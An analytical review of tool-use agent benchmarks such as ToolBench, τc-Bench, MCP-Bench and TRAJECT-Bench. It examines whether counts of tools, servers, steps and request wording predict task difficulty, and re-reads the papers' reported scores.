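The high I2 scores are probably due in large part to requests that nobody could fulfil. Under ToolBench's rules, an agent passes an unsolvable request if it gives up or says it can't help. It can also pass a solvable request this way, as long as it has tried all the functions and none returned anything useful.

Asking a model to write a story around randomly chosen tools naturally produces some unsolvable requests. In one example from the prompt, the user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and throw a party for it, and asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used automated checks to estimate that the available functions could not solve 18.2% of ToolBench's training instructions. In one such case, the user asks for a new temporary email address, but the functions can only list email domains and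 fetch messages. Another check flagged 22.1% of the instructions as incoherent.

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked three language models which of the 1,100 test requests were solvable. The share that failed this check was 21% at I1, 42.5% at I2 and 39% at I3. The backtracking scores in the table follow the same order, with I2 highest and I1 lowest. So agents may have done well on I2 because it had the largest share of requests that they could pass by giving up.

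Guo and colleagues then tested models only on the solvable requests. They used stored or simulated responses where the real services no longer worked, and they used a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge. These are their results for similar models, averaged over the requests at each level.

| Solvable requests only, 2024 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 474 | 230 | 61 |
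| ChatGPT, one path | 51.1 | 39.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4, one path | 50.4 | 44.6 | 48.1 |
| ToolLLaMA, one path | 36.3 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
| ChatGPT, backtracking | 64.5 | 55.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4, backtracking | 58.5 | 54.9 | 66.4 |
| ToolLLaMA, backtracking | 47.6 | 42.1 | 53.6 |

I2 goes from the easiest level to the hardest, with the lowest score in all ten of Guo and colleagues' runs, four of which are not in the table. I3, which can have the widest spread of tools, has the highest score in all five backtracking runs. I3 has only 61 requests, so its lead over I1 could be chance, but scores certainly don't fall steadily from I1 to I3.

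The judge is another source of error. In 2023 it was ChatGPT, which agreed with people on 87.1% of pass decisions. Guo and colleagues later ran the original judging method several times on the same 200 I1 requests. It labelled 151 to 168 of them solvable after one-path runs, but only 116 to 132 after backtracking runs. Between the two, the average pass rate rose from 34% to 51%, although the number of answers judged solved rose only from about 18 to 20. By then only 44.4% of calls to ToolBench's functions succeeded, so the 2023 results were probably less distorted. Still, this 17-point rise is larger than most of the gaps between levels.

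The levels also differ in how familiar the tools are. Two-thirds of the I1 test requests and half of the I2 requests use tools or whole categories left out of the training data, while I3 has no such group. Models trained on ToolBench therefore have an advantage on I3. But the scores don't follow the expected order even in the groups with familiar tools, where GPT-4 with backtracking scored 60.0 on I1, 79.5 on I2 and 71.0 on I3.

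### Finding tools is harder than using them

In most of these tests, the agent received the right functions along with the request. Newer studies also make agents find them in the full library. In *ToolOmni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search repeatedly until it has the tools it needs. *ToolWeaver* instead trained a model to name tools from memory, using a short code for each. Both studies use the solvable requests and an AI judge.

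| Percentage passed | I1 | I2 | I3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOmni, tools given | 60.7 | 50.9 | 52.5 |
| ToolOmni, tools to find | 59.2 | 58.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-3.5, tools given | 56.6 | 47.8 | 54.6 |
| GPT-3.5, tools to find | 51.4 | 41.2 | 34.4 |
| ToolWeaver, tools to find | 53.2 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tools to find | 52.3 | 40.4 | 24.9 |

When given the tools, ToolOmni and GPT-3.5 both did worse on I2 than on I1, but neither did worse on I3 than on I2. When GPT-3.5 had to find the tools itself, it scored five points lower on I1, seven lower on I2 and 20 lower on I3. A wide spread of tools seems to add more difficulty to finding them than to using them.

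Fang and colleagues' search results support the same conclusion. A standard tool-search model ranked a correct tool first for 76% of I1 requests, 63% of I2 requests and only 28% of I3 requests. ToolWeaver's figures were 91%, 90% and 88%, and its success on I3 was almost the same as on I1.

However, Huang and colleagues report 77.5% on I3 for a search model of the same name, and GPT-3.5 passed only 34.4% of I3 requests when it used that model. Ranking one correct tool first may not help much when a request needs several.

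### Does a category boundary mark a different skill?

RapidAPI's categories exist to help developers browse, so there is little reason to expect them to match what agents find difficult. Collections are also narrower than categories, so the tools in an I3 request can be more closely related than those in an I2 request. Two tools from a database collection probably have more in common than two random tools from the "Data" category.

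Crossing a category boundary may even make some decisions easier, since a weather tool and a hotel tool are easier to tell apart than two weather tools. In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose tools by first restricting its searches to a single category, because the candidates are then more alike and harder to tell apart.

ToolBench's unfamiliar tools allow a more direct test of whether each category needs its own skill. If it does, a model trained on some categories should do worse on the others. With backtracking, ToolLLaMA passed 57% of I1 requests with familiar tools, 61% with new tools from familiar categories and 62% with tools from new categories. GPT-4, which had no ToolBench training, scored 60%, 71.5% and 67% on the same groups, putting it 3, 10.5 and 5 points ahead. New tools may have hurt ToolLLaMA's performance, but new categories did not hurt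 it further. ToolWeaver also did slightly better on new categories (57.4%) than on new tools from familiar ones (54.9%).

This evidence suggests that the categories differ mostly in name. I3 is a reasonable test of finding tools in a large library, but a poor choice for the hardest level of a difficulty scale.

### Coverage across a whole benchmark

ToolBench measures breadth within a task, as do benchmarks that count the connected services (MCP servers) each task needs. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead measures what it calls coverage, the number of different tool combinations a benchmark requires across all its tasks. If a benchmark consisted of fifty copies of the travel-budget task, for fifty similar teams, each copy would need three tools, but the benchmark would test only one combination.

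Keren and colleagues studied τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A second language model plays the customer. The agent looks up and changes records in a database, and passes if the database ends in the right state. They describe each task by its tool sequence, the ordered list of tool names in the reference trajectory. The 50 airline tasks have only 30 different sequences.

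Low coverage matters even if it doesn't affect the average score. An agent that can handle one common sequence gets credit for every task that repeats it, so its score is less useful for predicting how it would do on other work.

### How TASTE builds tasks

TASTE automatically makes new tasks with better coverage. Like ToolBench, it starts from tools and then writes the request, but it first learns which tools make sense together.

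It begins with a simple statistical model that picks each tool based on the previous two. A language model judges whether whole sequences could come from a realistic request, and TASTE keeps separate counts for the plausible and implausible ones. The chance of picking tool t after the pair c is proportional to

(S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c))^T

where S⁺ is the estimated share of cases in which t follows c in plausible sequences, and S⁻ is the same share for implausible ones. If a booking change follows a certain pair in 30% of plausible cases and 10% of implausible ones, its ratio is 3. Changing a reservation just after cancelling it would get a low ratio. The exponent T starts at 3 and falls towards 1, which makes the choices less concentrated over time.

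TASTE tries 3,000 times to generate a sequence, updating the counts as it goes. In the airline domain, the judge accepted 86.7% of sequences from the trained model, compared with 6.7% of sequences made by picking tools at random.

The trained model then generates 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 calls. TASTE groups similar sequences and keeps the most central one in each group. It measures similarity by the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. Swapping one kind of flight search for another counts as 0.33, swapping tools that both read data or both change it usually counts as 0.66, and any other edit counts as 1. There are as many groups as tasks in the original benchmark, 50 for the airline domain and 114 for each of the others.

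A language model next invents a customer, a set of instructions and the database records for each sequence. To check that the task is solvable, another agent attempts it with the correct calls as hints, shuffled and with some details missing. Among existing airline and retail tasks of known validity, at least 97% of those that passed this check were valid.

These base tasks are deliberately clear, and TASTE then makes them harder in three passes. It plans ways to mislead the agent, adds decoy records to the database, and rewrites the customer's instructions to exploit them. If the new version fails the checks, TASTE tries again, then tries a milder version, and uses the base task if that fails too.

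One airline task has two versions, and the correct solution has the same ten calls in both. In the base version, the customer gives both reservation numbers and asks for each change in turn. In the harder version, the same customer makes the agent look up the reservations, has two similar bookings to the New York area, insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, and demands $150 in compensation instead of $50.

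Keren and colleagues compared TASTE's statistical model with asking GPT-6 Luna to write airline sequences directly. Out of 100 sequences from each method, 68 of TASTE's were distinct, compared with 56 of GPT-6 Luna's. The improvement is not huge, and they did not check how many sequences from either method were plausible.

### τc-Bench and the fall in scores

τc-Bench has more than twice as many tool combinations as the older τ²-Bench by most of Keren and colleagues' counts. The number of different three-tool runs rose from 24 to 333 for airline tasks, 92 to 418 for retail and 86 to 365 for telecom. But longer tasks contain more three-tool runs, and the average airline reference trajectory grew from 2.84 calls to 11.36. The number of different complete sequences rose much less, from 30 to 50 for airline tasks and 94 to 114 for telecom.

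Length doesn't explain all of the increase. In the original airline tasks, 32% of three-tool runs were distinct, compared with 71% in the new ones.

The study's headline result is that Gemini-3-Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 on τ²-Bench to 0.28–0.61 on τc-Bench. The 0.28 is the share of airline tasks that it passed on all three of three attempts, for which the original figure was 0.68. The other numbers are success rates for single attempts, which give a fairer comparison:

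| Gemini-3-Flash, single attempts | Customer played by Gemini-3-Flash | Customer played by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.82 → 0.56 |
| Retail | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.87 → 0.55 |
| Telecom | 0.90 → 0.55 | 0.94 → 0.61 |

The drop is still large, but other models' scores fell less. With Gemini-3-Flash as the customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 0.72 on the original airline tasks but 0.64 on the new ones, so the new tasks separate models that the original ones did not. DeepSeek-3.1 stayed at 0.47 on the retail tasks.

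### How much of the fall comes from breadth

Wider tool coverage probably accounts for very little of the drop in average score on τc-Bench. Coverage is a property of the whole set of tasks, so raising it doesn't make any single task harder. It can lower the average only if the added tool combinations are harder than the old ones, and τc-Bench changed other things at the same time.

Keren and colleagues tested two agents on base and hardened versions of airline and retail tasks, using the same tool sequences. Hardening lowered success by 36–55%. With the same simulated customer, Gemini-3-Flash's success rate fell in total by 53% on airline tasks and 50% on retail tasks from τ²-Bench to τc-Bench. Hardening therefore leaves little of the drop for coverage and length to explain, although the very clear wording of the base tasks may have hidden some of the effect of coverage and length.

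Length probably contributes too. Agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on tasks with long reference trajectories than on those with short ones.

The best evidence on breadth comes from a smaller experiment with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. Keren and colleagues used TASTE to make 50 base tasks, made harder versions of them, and compared both sets with 24 of AppWorld's original tasks.

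| Percentage completed | Original | TASTE base | TASTE hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7 | 84.0 | 54.0 |

Three of the four agents did better on the base tasks than on the originals, and the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did about the same. Scores fell only after hardening, by 24 to 34 points. The original tasks are a small, separate set, and DeepSeek-3.1's jump from 41.7% to 84% suggests that the base tasks were unusually easy to follow. None of these experiments changes the variety of tool combinations while keeping everything else the same.

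## MCP-Bench, MCP-AgentBench and Toolathlon: counting connected services

ToolBench measured breadth with a marketplace's categories, while many newer benchmarks count MCP servers. A server usually provides the tools of one application or service, such as a calendar or a medical database, so anyone with a reference solution can count the servers it uses. In *MCP-Atlas*, 52% of the 1,000 tasks need two servers, 38% need three and 9% need four or more.

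*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) uses this count to pick difficult tasks for testing agents that simulate tool calls before making them. The paper uses 24 two- and three-server tasks from MCP-Bench and calls them its "primary difficulty proxy".

### MCP-Bench: one server or several

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) connected agents to 28 working servers with 250 tools, in fields such as finance, travel and medicine. The BioMCP server, for biomedical research, has 35 tools, while a movie recommender server has one.

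OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the tasks in MCP-Bench. It first looked for dependency chains, in which one tool's output supplies the next tool's input. For tasks with several servers, it looked for chains that crossed servers. It turned the chains into tasks, and a filter removed any that scored below 9 out of 10 for solvability or below 5 out of 10 for usefulness. The model then rewrote the remaining tasks without naming the tools or steps, and people checked the results. This produced 56 tasks with one server, 30 with two and 18 with three.

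In one two-server task, the user is studying why melanoma patients with a particular mutation become resistant to treatment. The request has six parts, including recent papers, clinical trials still recruiting, and reports of side effects. Wang and colleagues list 21 useful tools for it, on BioMCP and a paper-search server. As in every MCP-Bench task, the agent also sees ten servers it doesn't need, which add more than 100 tools.

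The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and averages four parts. One comes from automatic checks on whether the agent's calls are valid and run without errors. For the other three, o4-mini judges how well the agent completed the task, used its tools and planned its work. Wang and colleagues' main comparison groups two- and three-server tasks together.

| Model | One server | Two or three servers | Change |
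|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.749 | 0.750 | +0.001 |
| o3 | 0.720 | 0.710 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.702 | 0.649 | −0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.684 | 0.678 | −0.006 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.590 | 0.520 | −0.070 |
| Nova Micro | 0.520 | 0.493 | −0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.438 | 0.415 | −0.023 |
| Average of all 20 models | 0.621 | 0.590 | −0.031 |

The best model, GPT-5, did not decline, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly did. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that strong models stay stable while weak ones degrade is only roughly true. They count Qwen3-235B among the stable models, although its drop is the second largest of the 20. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost less than the average. The six best models overall lost 0.022 on average and the six worst 0.035, which is not a big difference.

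MCP-Bench also attributes the decline from one server to several mainly to planning, with agents respecting dependencies less well and using parallel calls less. But its scores fell more for tool use. Averaged over the 20 models, the judge's scores for choosing suitable tools and supplying the right parameters fell by 0.085 and 0.090, while the two planning scores each fell by less than 0.02. The score for fulfilling the task rose slightly, and 13 of the 20 models did better on it with several servers than with one.

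Tasks with several servers also took more calls, with the average run rising from 46 to 55 and o3's from 23 to 34. The longer runs may therefore explain part of even the small drop in the overall score. Wang and colleagues add that scores fluctuate with the number of servers instead of falling smoothly, which is unsurprising with only 18 three-server tasks.

### MCP-AgentBench: servers crossed with call pattern

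A better test would vary the number of servers and the pattern of calls separately, as *MCP-AgentBench*, by Guo, Xu and colleagues, does. It has 600 queries on 33 servers, which together offer 188 tools. Each query involves either one server or several, and takes a single call, parallel calls or sequential calls. This gives six categories, with 100 queries in each. OpenAI's o3-mini grades the agent's final answer against a reference answer. Its verdict matched the majority verdict of three human experts on 55 of 60 sampled answers.

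Guo and colleagues tested ten models, most of them in two ways. With ReAct, a common method for building agents, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. With native tool calling, it uses its own built-in format for calls. This gave 17 runs, with these average pass rates:

| | Single call | Parallel calls | Sequential calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 61.8% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
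| Several servers | 57.1% | 35.8% | 38.3% |

For tasks that take one call, moving from one server to several lowers the pass rate by only five points. Much of that drop comes from the run of Qwen3-235B with native tool calling, which often failed to make any call and fell from 68% to 20%, although the same model had the best average of all with ReAct. Without that run, the drop is two points. The drop is larger for tasks that take several calls, at 17 points for parallel calls and 11 for sequential calls.

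In the single-call column, "several servers" must mean that several were available to the agent, since one call can only go to one server. Guo and colleagues filled the several-server categories with randomly chosen servers until the agent had close to 128 tools, the most that many models accept. The small gap in this column suggests that agents could usually find one tool in a long list. If the long list were the only reason for the drop on parallel tasks, and each choice failed independently, those tasks would need at least five such choices each.

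Parallel calls show the largest drop even though they don't depend on each other, so passing results between servers can't be the main problem either. Agents may have answered only part of a request, one of the common errors that Guo and colleagues describe.

On one server, tasks with parallel calls scored 8 points lower than single-call tasks, and tasks with sequential calls scored 12 points lower. With several servers, the drops were 21 and 19 points respectively. Breadth and length therefore seem to increase each other's effect on difficulty, which a scale that adds points for each would not capture.

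The grid fixes the pattern of calls but not their number, so a parallel task on several servers may need more calls than a parallel task on one. Each category also has its own 100 queries, so a five-point gap between categories could easily come from the choice of queries, though a 17-point gap probably doesn't.

Guo and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4 as an exception because it did better with several servers than with one. They explain that it tended to answer simple questions from memory, while harder tasks forced it to use the tools. With native tool calling, going from one server to several raised its score from 61% to 74% on single-call tasks but barely changed it on the others (54% to 53% for parallel and 52% to 54% for sequential). With ReAct, its score fell from 50% to 27% on parallel tasks and from 57% to 33% on sequential ones. So whether adding servers raises or lowers a model's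 score can depend on how the agent makes its calls.

### MCPAgentBench: every tool is a server

*MCPAgentBench* is a different benchmark from MCP-AgentBench. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 141 simulated servers for it, each with exactly one tool, so the number of servers a task needs equals the number of different tools it needs.

The 178 tasks fall into four grades. In 60 of them the agent needs one tool, in 40 it needs two tools in parallel, in 40 it needs two in sequence, and in 38 it needs a longer combination. Half of the tasks come from daily life, and the rest from professional work such as research and software engineering. By default, the agent chooses from a list of 20 tools that includes distractors. These are the average scores of the eleven models, recalculated from their individual results because the paper's own averages differ from them by up to two points:

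| | One tool | Two in parallel | Two in sequence | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily tasks | 90.5 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 48.6 |
| Professional tasks | 85.2 | 62.4 | 48.6 | 34.8 |

Scores fall steadily here, and faster than the p^n model predicts. For daily tasks, the model predicts about 82% on two calls, but the agents averaged 69% to 75%. Strict grading may be one reason. An agent passes only if it makes exactly the calls in the stored solution, usually with the same parameters, so one harmless extra lookup counts as a failure.

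A task's subject affects its difficulty about as much as the number of calls does. Two calls in sequence on a professional task were as hard as a longer combination of calls on a daily task. A grade based only on tools or servers would put those tasks in different tiers.

Liu and colleagues also give a stricter score, which measures efficiency rather than difficulty. It requires the agent to run calls in parallel or in sequence exactly as the solution does. GPT-5 completed 74% of the daily tasks that involve two parallel tools but scored zero under the stricter rule, because it always made its calls one at a time.

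The stricter score also gives some reason to doubt that the tasks labeled "sequence" are sequential. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86% of the daily tasks labeled as using two tools in sequence, but only 51% in the required order, because it often sent both calls at once. If an agent can make the second call correctly without seeing the first result, the task wasn't truly sequential. For some tools, though, the grader checks only the tool's name, not the parameters, so it may have accepted a few second calls that were wrong.

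### Toolathlon: long tasks in realistic applications

The tasks in these three benchmarks mostly involve looking things up. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toolathlon, in which agents also have to change things in working software. It has 108 tasks and 32 applications with 604 tools between them. The applications range from Google Calendar and the note-taking program Notion to online shops and company databases. Each task comes with fewer than ten servers, but the agent sees all the tools on them, between 28 and 128.

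In one task, the agent has to grade a programming assignment. It finds the students' submissions in an email inbox, downloads and runs each program, and enters 10 or 0 points in Canvas, a course-management system. Some students have submitted more than once, and only the latest version counts. A script then checks whether the right grades are in Canvas.

In Toolathlon, the agent has at most 100 turns. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to train small models in *PhGPO*. Their reference solutions, which they had verified as successful, averaged 13.48 tool calls. If some tasks were left out because they had no verified solution, the average for all 108 tasks is probably higher.

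In late 2025, the best model on Toolathlon, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 38.6% of its attempts and took 20.2 turns on average. GPT-5 scored 30.6%, and the best model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, scored 20.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 52% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 20% all three times, so about a third of the tasks looked easy or hard depending on the attempt.

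Those scores are a year old and are probably a poor guide to the best current agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.2% on Toolathlon, not far behind the leaders. On MCP-Atlas it came last of 20 models with 40.2%, while the newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.1% and Meta's Muse Spark scored 82.2%. *PhGPO* reports a 2026 Toolathlon score of 20.3% for a small trained model, but it isn't comparable because GPT-4o, rather than Toolathlon's scripts, judged success.

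### Success against the number of turns

In their main difficulty analysis, Li and colleagues split Toolathlon's tasks into three equal groups, Easy, Medium and Hard, by the average number of turns all the models took on each task, not by the number of applications. Success was generally lower in the groups with more turns. But Medium and Hard were about equally difficult, and both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on Hard than on Medium.

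These turn counts are observed, so they partly reflect the models' habits. If most models give up early on a task, its average falls and it can end up in an easier group. Li and colleagues suspect that stopping too soon explains some of the failures. For example, one task was to make a table of long-lasting hit songs for every year of the 1940s. Grok Code Fast 1 finished 1940, told the user to repeat the steps for the other nine years, and ended the task after 66 turns.

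Newer models may already stop early less often. On MCP-Atlas, stopping early caused 43% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures and 41% of GPT-5.4's, but less than 4% of GPT-5.5's and Claude Opus 4.7's. The two newer models more often failed because they misunderstood the task or combined the results incorrectly. If the same is true on Toolathlon, grouping its tasks by how many turns newer models take could give a different order.

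The length of a run can be a poor guide to whether the agent succeeded, as two of Li and colleagues' examples show. Claude Sonnet 4 made 45 calls to sort job applicants in Notion and send rejection emails, and got everything right. In another task, it made 47 calls to find the best version of a trained model and publish it online. It chose the right version but failed the task because it did not upload the images used on the model's page.

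The contents of an application also affect a task's difficulty. Li and colleagues point out that a folder with one useful file is easier to work with than a folder with ten files, some useful and some irrelevant, even when the instructions are almost identical. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to go through the work of more than ten software developers and list it in Notion. It entered 91 rows instead of 116. With two developers, the task would need the same applications but far less work.

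The newer *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups tasks by whether one agent can do them efficiently or should give parts of them to helper agents, rather than by how many applications they use. It covers 166 tasks from Toolathlon-Gym, an environment with the same kinds of work, and classifies 89 as needing helpers and 77 as not needing them. The labels depend on how much of the work can run in parallel and how much material the agent has to read along the way.

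### When one server is harder than two

Counting servers can rank tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. Suppose a user asks for the local time in Nairobi and whether it is raining there. The agent needs a clock server and a weather server, each with one obvious tool. If it gets each lookup right 98% of the time, it gets both right about 96% of the time.

Suppose a doctor asks for a patient's risk of stroke, and the agent has one medical server with forty calculators. Several estimate heart or stroke risk, but for different kinds of patients and with different units. If the agent picks the right calculator 80% of the time and, when it does, fills it in correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds 72% of the time. This task needs only one server and one call, so it ranks as the easier task by either count.

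The percentages are made up, but the situation is realistic. One of MCP-Bench's servers has 22 medical calculators. The single-call results from MCP-AgentBench also suggest that offering several unrelated servers does little harm by itself.

Like ToolBench's tool count, the server count depends on how developers bundle functions. If somebody merged the clock and the weather service into one travel server, the Nairobi task would drop from two servers to one without becoming easier. In MCP-Bench, the movie recommender, a fruit database and a list of academic conferences have one tool each. A task that used all three would need three servers and three tools, and would rank above the melanoma task by server count, although the melanoma task has 21 useful tools on its two servers.

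## TRAJECT-Bench: the same tool sequence with plain and indirect wording

Counts of steps, tools and servers don't measure how clearly the user words a request. "Sort hotels by review score" and "hotels that past guests loved" may need the same tool with the same settings, but the second request leaves the agent to work that out. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of wording using 2,000 sets of tool calls, each with one plain request and one indirect request. Both requests need the same tools and the same number of calls, so any difference in success must come from the wording.

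### How the tasks are built

The tools come from RapidAPI, the marketplace that also supplied ToolBench's tools. He et al. ran the candidates and discarded those that failed or returned nothing useful. They also rewrote vague descriptions and removed most duplicates. This left 1,228 tools in ten domains, from 70 for email to 258 for finance. They report a total of 5,670 queries, but their counts by domain add up to 5,870. Those counts include 2,000 parallel tasks in two wordings each and 1,870 sequential tasks in one.

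TRAJECT-Bench built each parallel task from a type of work, such as finding accommodation. A language model chose a fixed number of tools, usually between 3 and a little over 10, and filled in their inputs so that no call needed another call's output. The model then wrote two versions of the request, one plain and one indirect.

Sequential tasks are harder to invent, because each tool has to supply something the next one can use. The researchers therefore built a graph of the tools, with an arrow from one tool to another whenever the first tool's output could be an input to the second. For example, an arrow runs from a tool that lists airport codes to a tool that describes the airport with a given code. They used the graph to write chains by hand, about five for each length, and a language model turned each chain into five tasks with specific names and dates.

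Some of the chains make sense. One lists the countries that have radio stations, finds stations in one of them, searches Spotify for artists in a station's genre, and opens an artist's profile. Others look padded. A seven-tool chain starts with a learning resource about diversity, finds a related speaker and a TED talk, and looks up a word from the talk's title in an English slang dictionary. It then translates the word into Turkish, looks up the translation in the same dictionary, and returns to the learning resources. Few people would ask for that, so success on it is weak evidence of how an agent would do on realistic seven-step tasks.

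### One task in two wordings

One of the travel tasks needs three parallel calls:

| Tool in the stored solution | Plain request | Indirect request |
|---|---|---|
| Priceline hotel reviews | Hotel reviews from Priceline.com | Recent guest feedback from "a major U.S. hotel aggregator", with pros and cons of central hotels |
| Booking.com languages | The languages Booking.com supports | The languages "the leading global booking portal" supports, and any gaps |
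| Cost-of-living city list | The city list for cost-of-living comparisons | A short list of major cities to compare |

The agent can almost choose the tools for the plain request by matching its words to the tool names. For the indirect request, it has to recognize Booking.com from a description and guess that the aggregator is Priceline, even though Hotels.com would fit that description about as well and TRAJECT-Bench also has Hotels.com tools.

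The indirect request also includes pros and cons and gaps, which are not in the plain one. The stored solution can't provide all of this, because its call for hotel reviews returned only an error. Neither request includes the hotel's ID number, so an agent could match that call only by finding the number elsewhere, such as in the tool's description. This is surprising because He, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in the published version of the paper that people checked every parameter against the request and that no stored solution needed correcting.

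### What happens as tools are added

TRAJECT-Bench scores an agent in several ways, three of which matter most here:

- Exact match is the share of tasks in which the agent's tools are identical to the stored ones. One missing, wrong or extra tool fails the task, but wrong parameters don't.
- Inclusion is the average share of the stored tools that the agent chose.
- Final-answer accuracy is the share of answers that a language model judges to match the stored answer.

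TRAJECT-Bench plots exact match against the number of tools in the reference trajectory. All the models did worse as the number rose, with the steepest drop between three and five tools. Claude-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 declined least, while o4-mini and Kimi-k2 dropped sharply beyond seven tools.

Exact match falls with length because every tool choice must be correct, as in the p^n model. If an agent picked each tool correctly 90% of the time, its inclusion score would be 90% at every length, but its exact match would fall by 14 points from three tools to five, 11 from five to seven and 9 from seven to nine. The bottleneck that He and colleagues see between short and medium-length tasks may therefore only reflect a constant error rate compounding over more tools. The sharp drops beyond seven tools are harder to explain this way, because a constant error rate would make the curve flatter there.

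Strict scoring doesn't explain the whole decline, though. On plain requests, Claude-4 scored 0.846 on exact match and 0.855 on inclusion. If its errors on each tool were independent, an exact match of 0.846 on five-tool tasks would imply an inclusion score of about 0.97. Because inclusion can never be lower than exact match and the two averages are almost equal, inclusion must fall with length nearly as fast as exact match does.

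The two scores also imply that when Claude-4 failed a plain request, it had chosen only about 6% of the right tools on average. That looks more like a missing or unusable answer than one wrong tool out of five. TRAJECT-Bench doesn't discuss this, and some of its reported numbers are wrong. For example, in one of the additional runs, o4-mini's inclusion score is lower than its exact match, which is impossible.

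Final-answer accuracy is usually higher than exact match, because an unnecessary lookup fails the exact-match test but may not spoil the answer, and a model can sometimes answer correctly without the tools. TRAJECT-Bench reports accuracy only as an average over all lengths, but *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that success on long tool-use tasks dropped sharply as the tasks required more calls. Early mistakes were hard to undo. In 95% of the failed runs, going back one step was not enough to recover, and in 76%, going back four steps was not enough.

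### The same tools, requested indirectly

TRAJECT-Bench tested ten models on the parallel tasks in both wordings, giving each model all the tools in the task's domain. Each arrow points from the result with plain wording to the result with indirect wording.

| Model | Exact match | Inclusion | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4 | 0.846 → 0.445 | 0.855 → 0.668 | 0.905 → 0.517 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 0.851 → 0.442 | 0.854 → 0.652 | 0.911 → 0.498 |
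| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.833 → 0.439 | 0.836 → 0.669 | 0.889 → 0.458 |
| Kimi-k2 | 0.815 → 0.321 | 0.876 → 0.666 | 0.902 → 0.448 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.817 → 0.155 | 0.825 → 0.589 | 0.834 → 0.380 |
| Claude-3.7 | 0.676 → 0.135 | 0.746 → 0.554 | 0.714 → 0.246 |
| Average of all ten | 0.787 → 0.314 | 0.810 → 0.619 | 0.842 → 0.415 |

These drops are very large, given that the rewording changes neither the number of steps nor the range of tools. On exact match, DeepSeek-V3.1 lost the least (39 points) and GPT-5-mini lost the most (66). Claude-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 performed best with extra tools, but each still lost about 40 points from indirect wording. Indirect requests also reveal differences between models that score about the same on plain ones. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were nearly tied with plain wording (0.817 and 0.823), but o4-mini scored more than twice as high with indirect wording (0.376 against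 0.155).

Indirect wording mainly hurts tool selection. When a model chose a right tool, it usually still filled in the parameters correctly, and the average score for parameters fell only from 0.80 to 0.72. On indirect requests, Claude-3.7 found 55% of the right tools but chose exactly the right set in only 13.5% of tasks.

Indirect wording does even more harm when a search program chooses which tools to show the model. The best of three such programs found 94.5% of the needed tools for plain requests but only 57.8% for indirect ones, and Claude-4's exact match on indirect requests fell to 0.028. These programs look for tools whose descriptions resemble the request, and an indirect request tends not to contain the words in those descriptions.

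Some of the drop probably comes from requests that have several reasonable solutions, when the benchmark stores only one. In one failed task, the user asks for "a quick read on recent air pollution". The model chooses a tool for current pollution, but the stored solution uses one for historical data. In a shopping task, the user asks Wayfair to show what's trending for "red office chair". The stored solution calls a tool that only completes search terms, so an agent that looked for chairs would fail.

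*TRAJECT-Bench* provides some evidence that ambiguity is not the main cause. Claude-4 judged how well each set of calls would solve the request, without seeing the stored solution. If models had mostly been choosing good alternatives, those scores should have stayed high. Instead, the score for Claude-4's own calls fell from 8.5 to 4.9, apparently out of ten. *AgentJudgeBench* found that AI judges of tool calling were at most 77% to 82% accurate on hard requests when they had no correct answer to compare against, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

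τc-Bench also made tasks harder while keeping the tool sequence fixed, and success fell. However, its harder versions added decoy records as well, while TRAJECT-Bench changed only the request.

### Parallel and sequential calls

The difference between parallel and sequential tasks is much smaller. Gemini-2.5-pro scored 0.851 on plain parallel tasks and 0.807 on sequential ones. Averaged over the ten models, exact match fell from 0.787 to 0.731. GPT-5-mini had the largest drop, 12 points, while Kimi-k2 did very slightly better on the sequential tasks.

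This comparison between parallel and sequential tasks is less reliable than the one between wordings, because the tasks themselves and their tools differ. The test also leaves out much of what makes a sequence hard. The model writes its whole plan at once and puts a placeholder wherever it needs an earlier result, so it never has to read a long output and pick out the right value.

Some of the chains aren't sequential. In one task, the agent has to find an Ed Sheeran song, get the track's details, and then download the lyrics using the track's ID number. The request already includes that number, so the agent could download the lyrics first. Steps that do depend on each other may therefore be harder for agents than these scores indicate.

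For the published version, He and colleagues added 200 travel tasks that combine the parallel and sequential structures. Each has three to seven stages in sequence, and a stage can need two or three parallel calls, so the longest could need about 20 calls. Claude-4 scored 0.710 on them, compared with 0.846 on plain parallel tasks and 0.819 on sequential ones.

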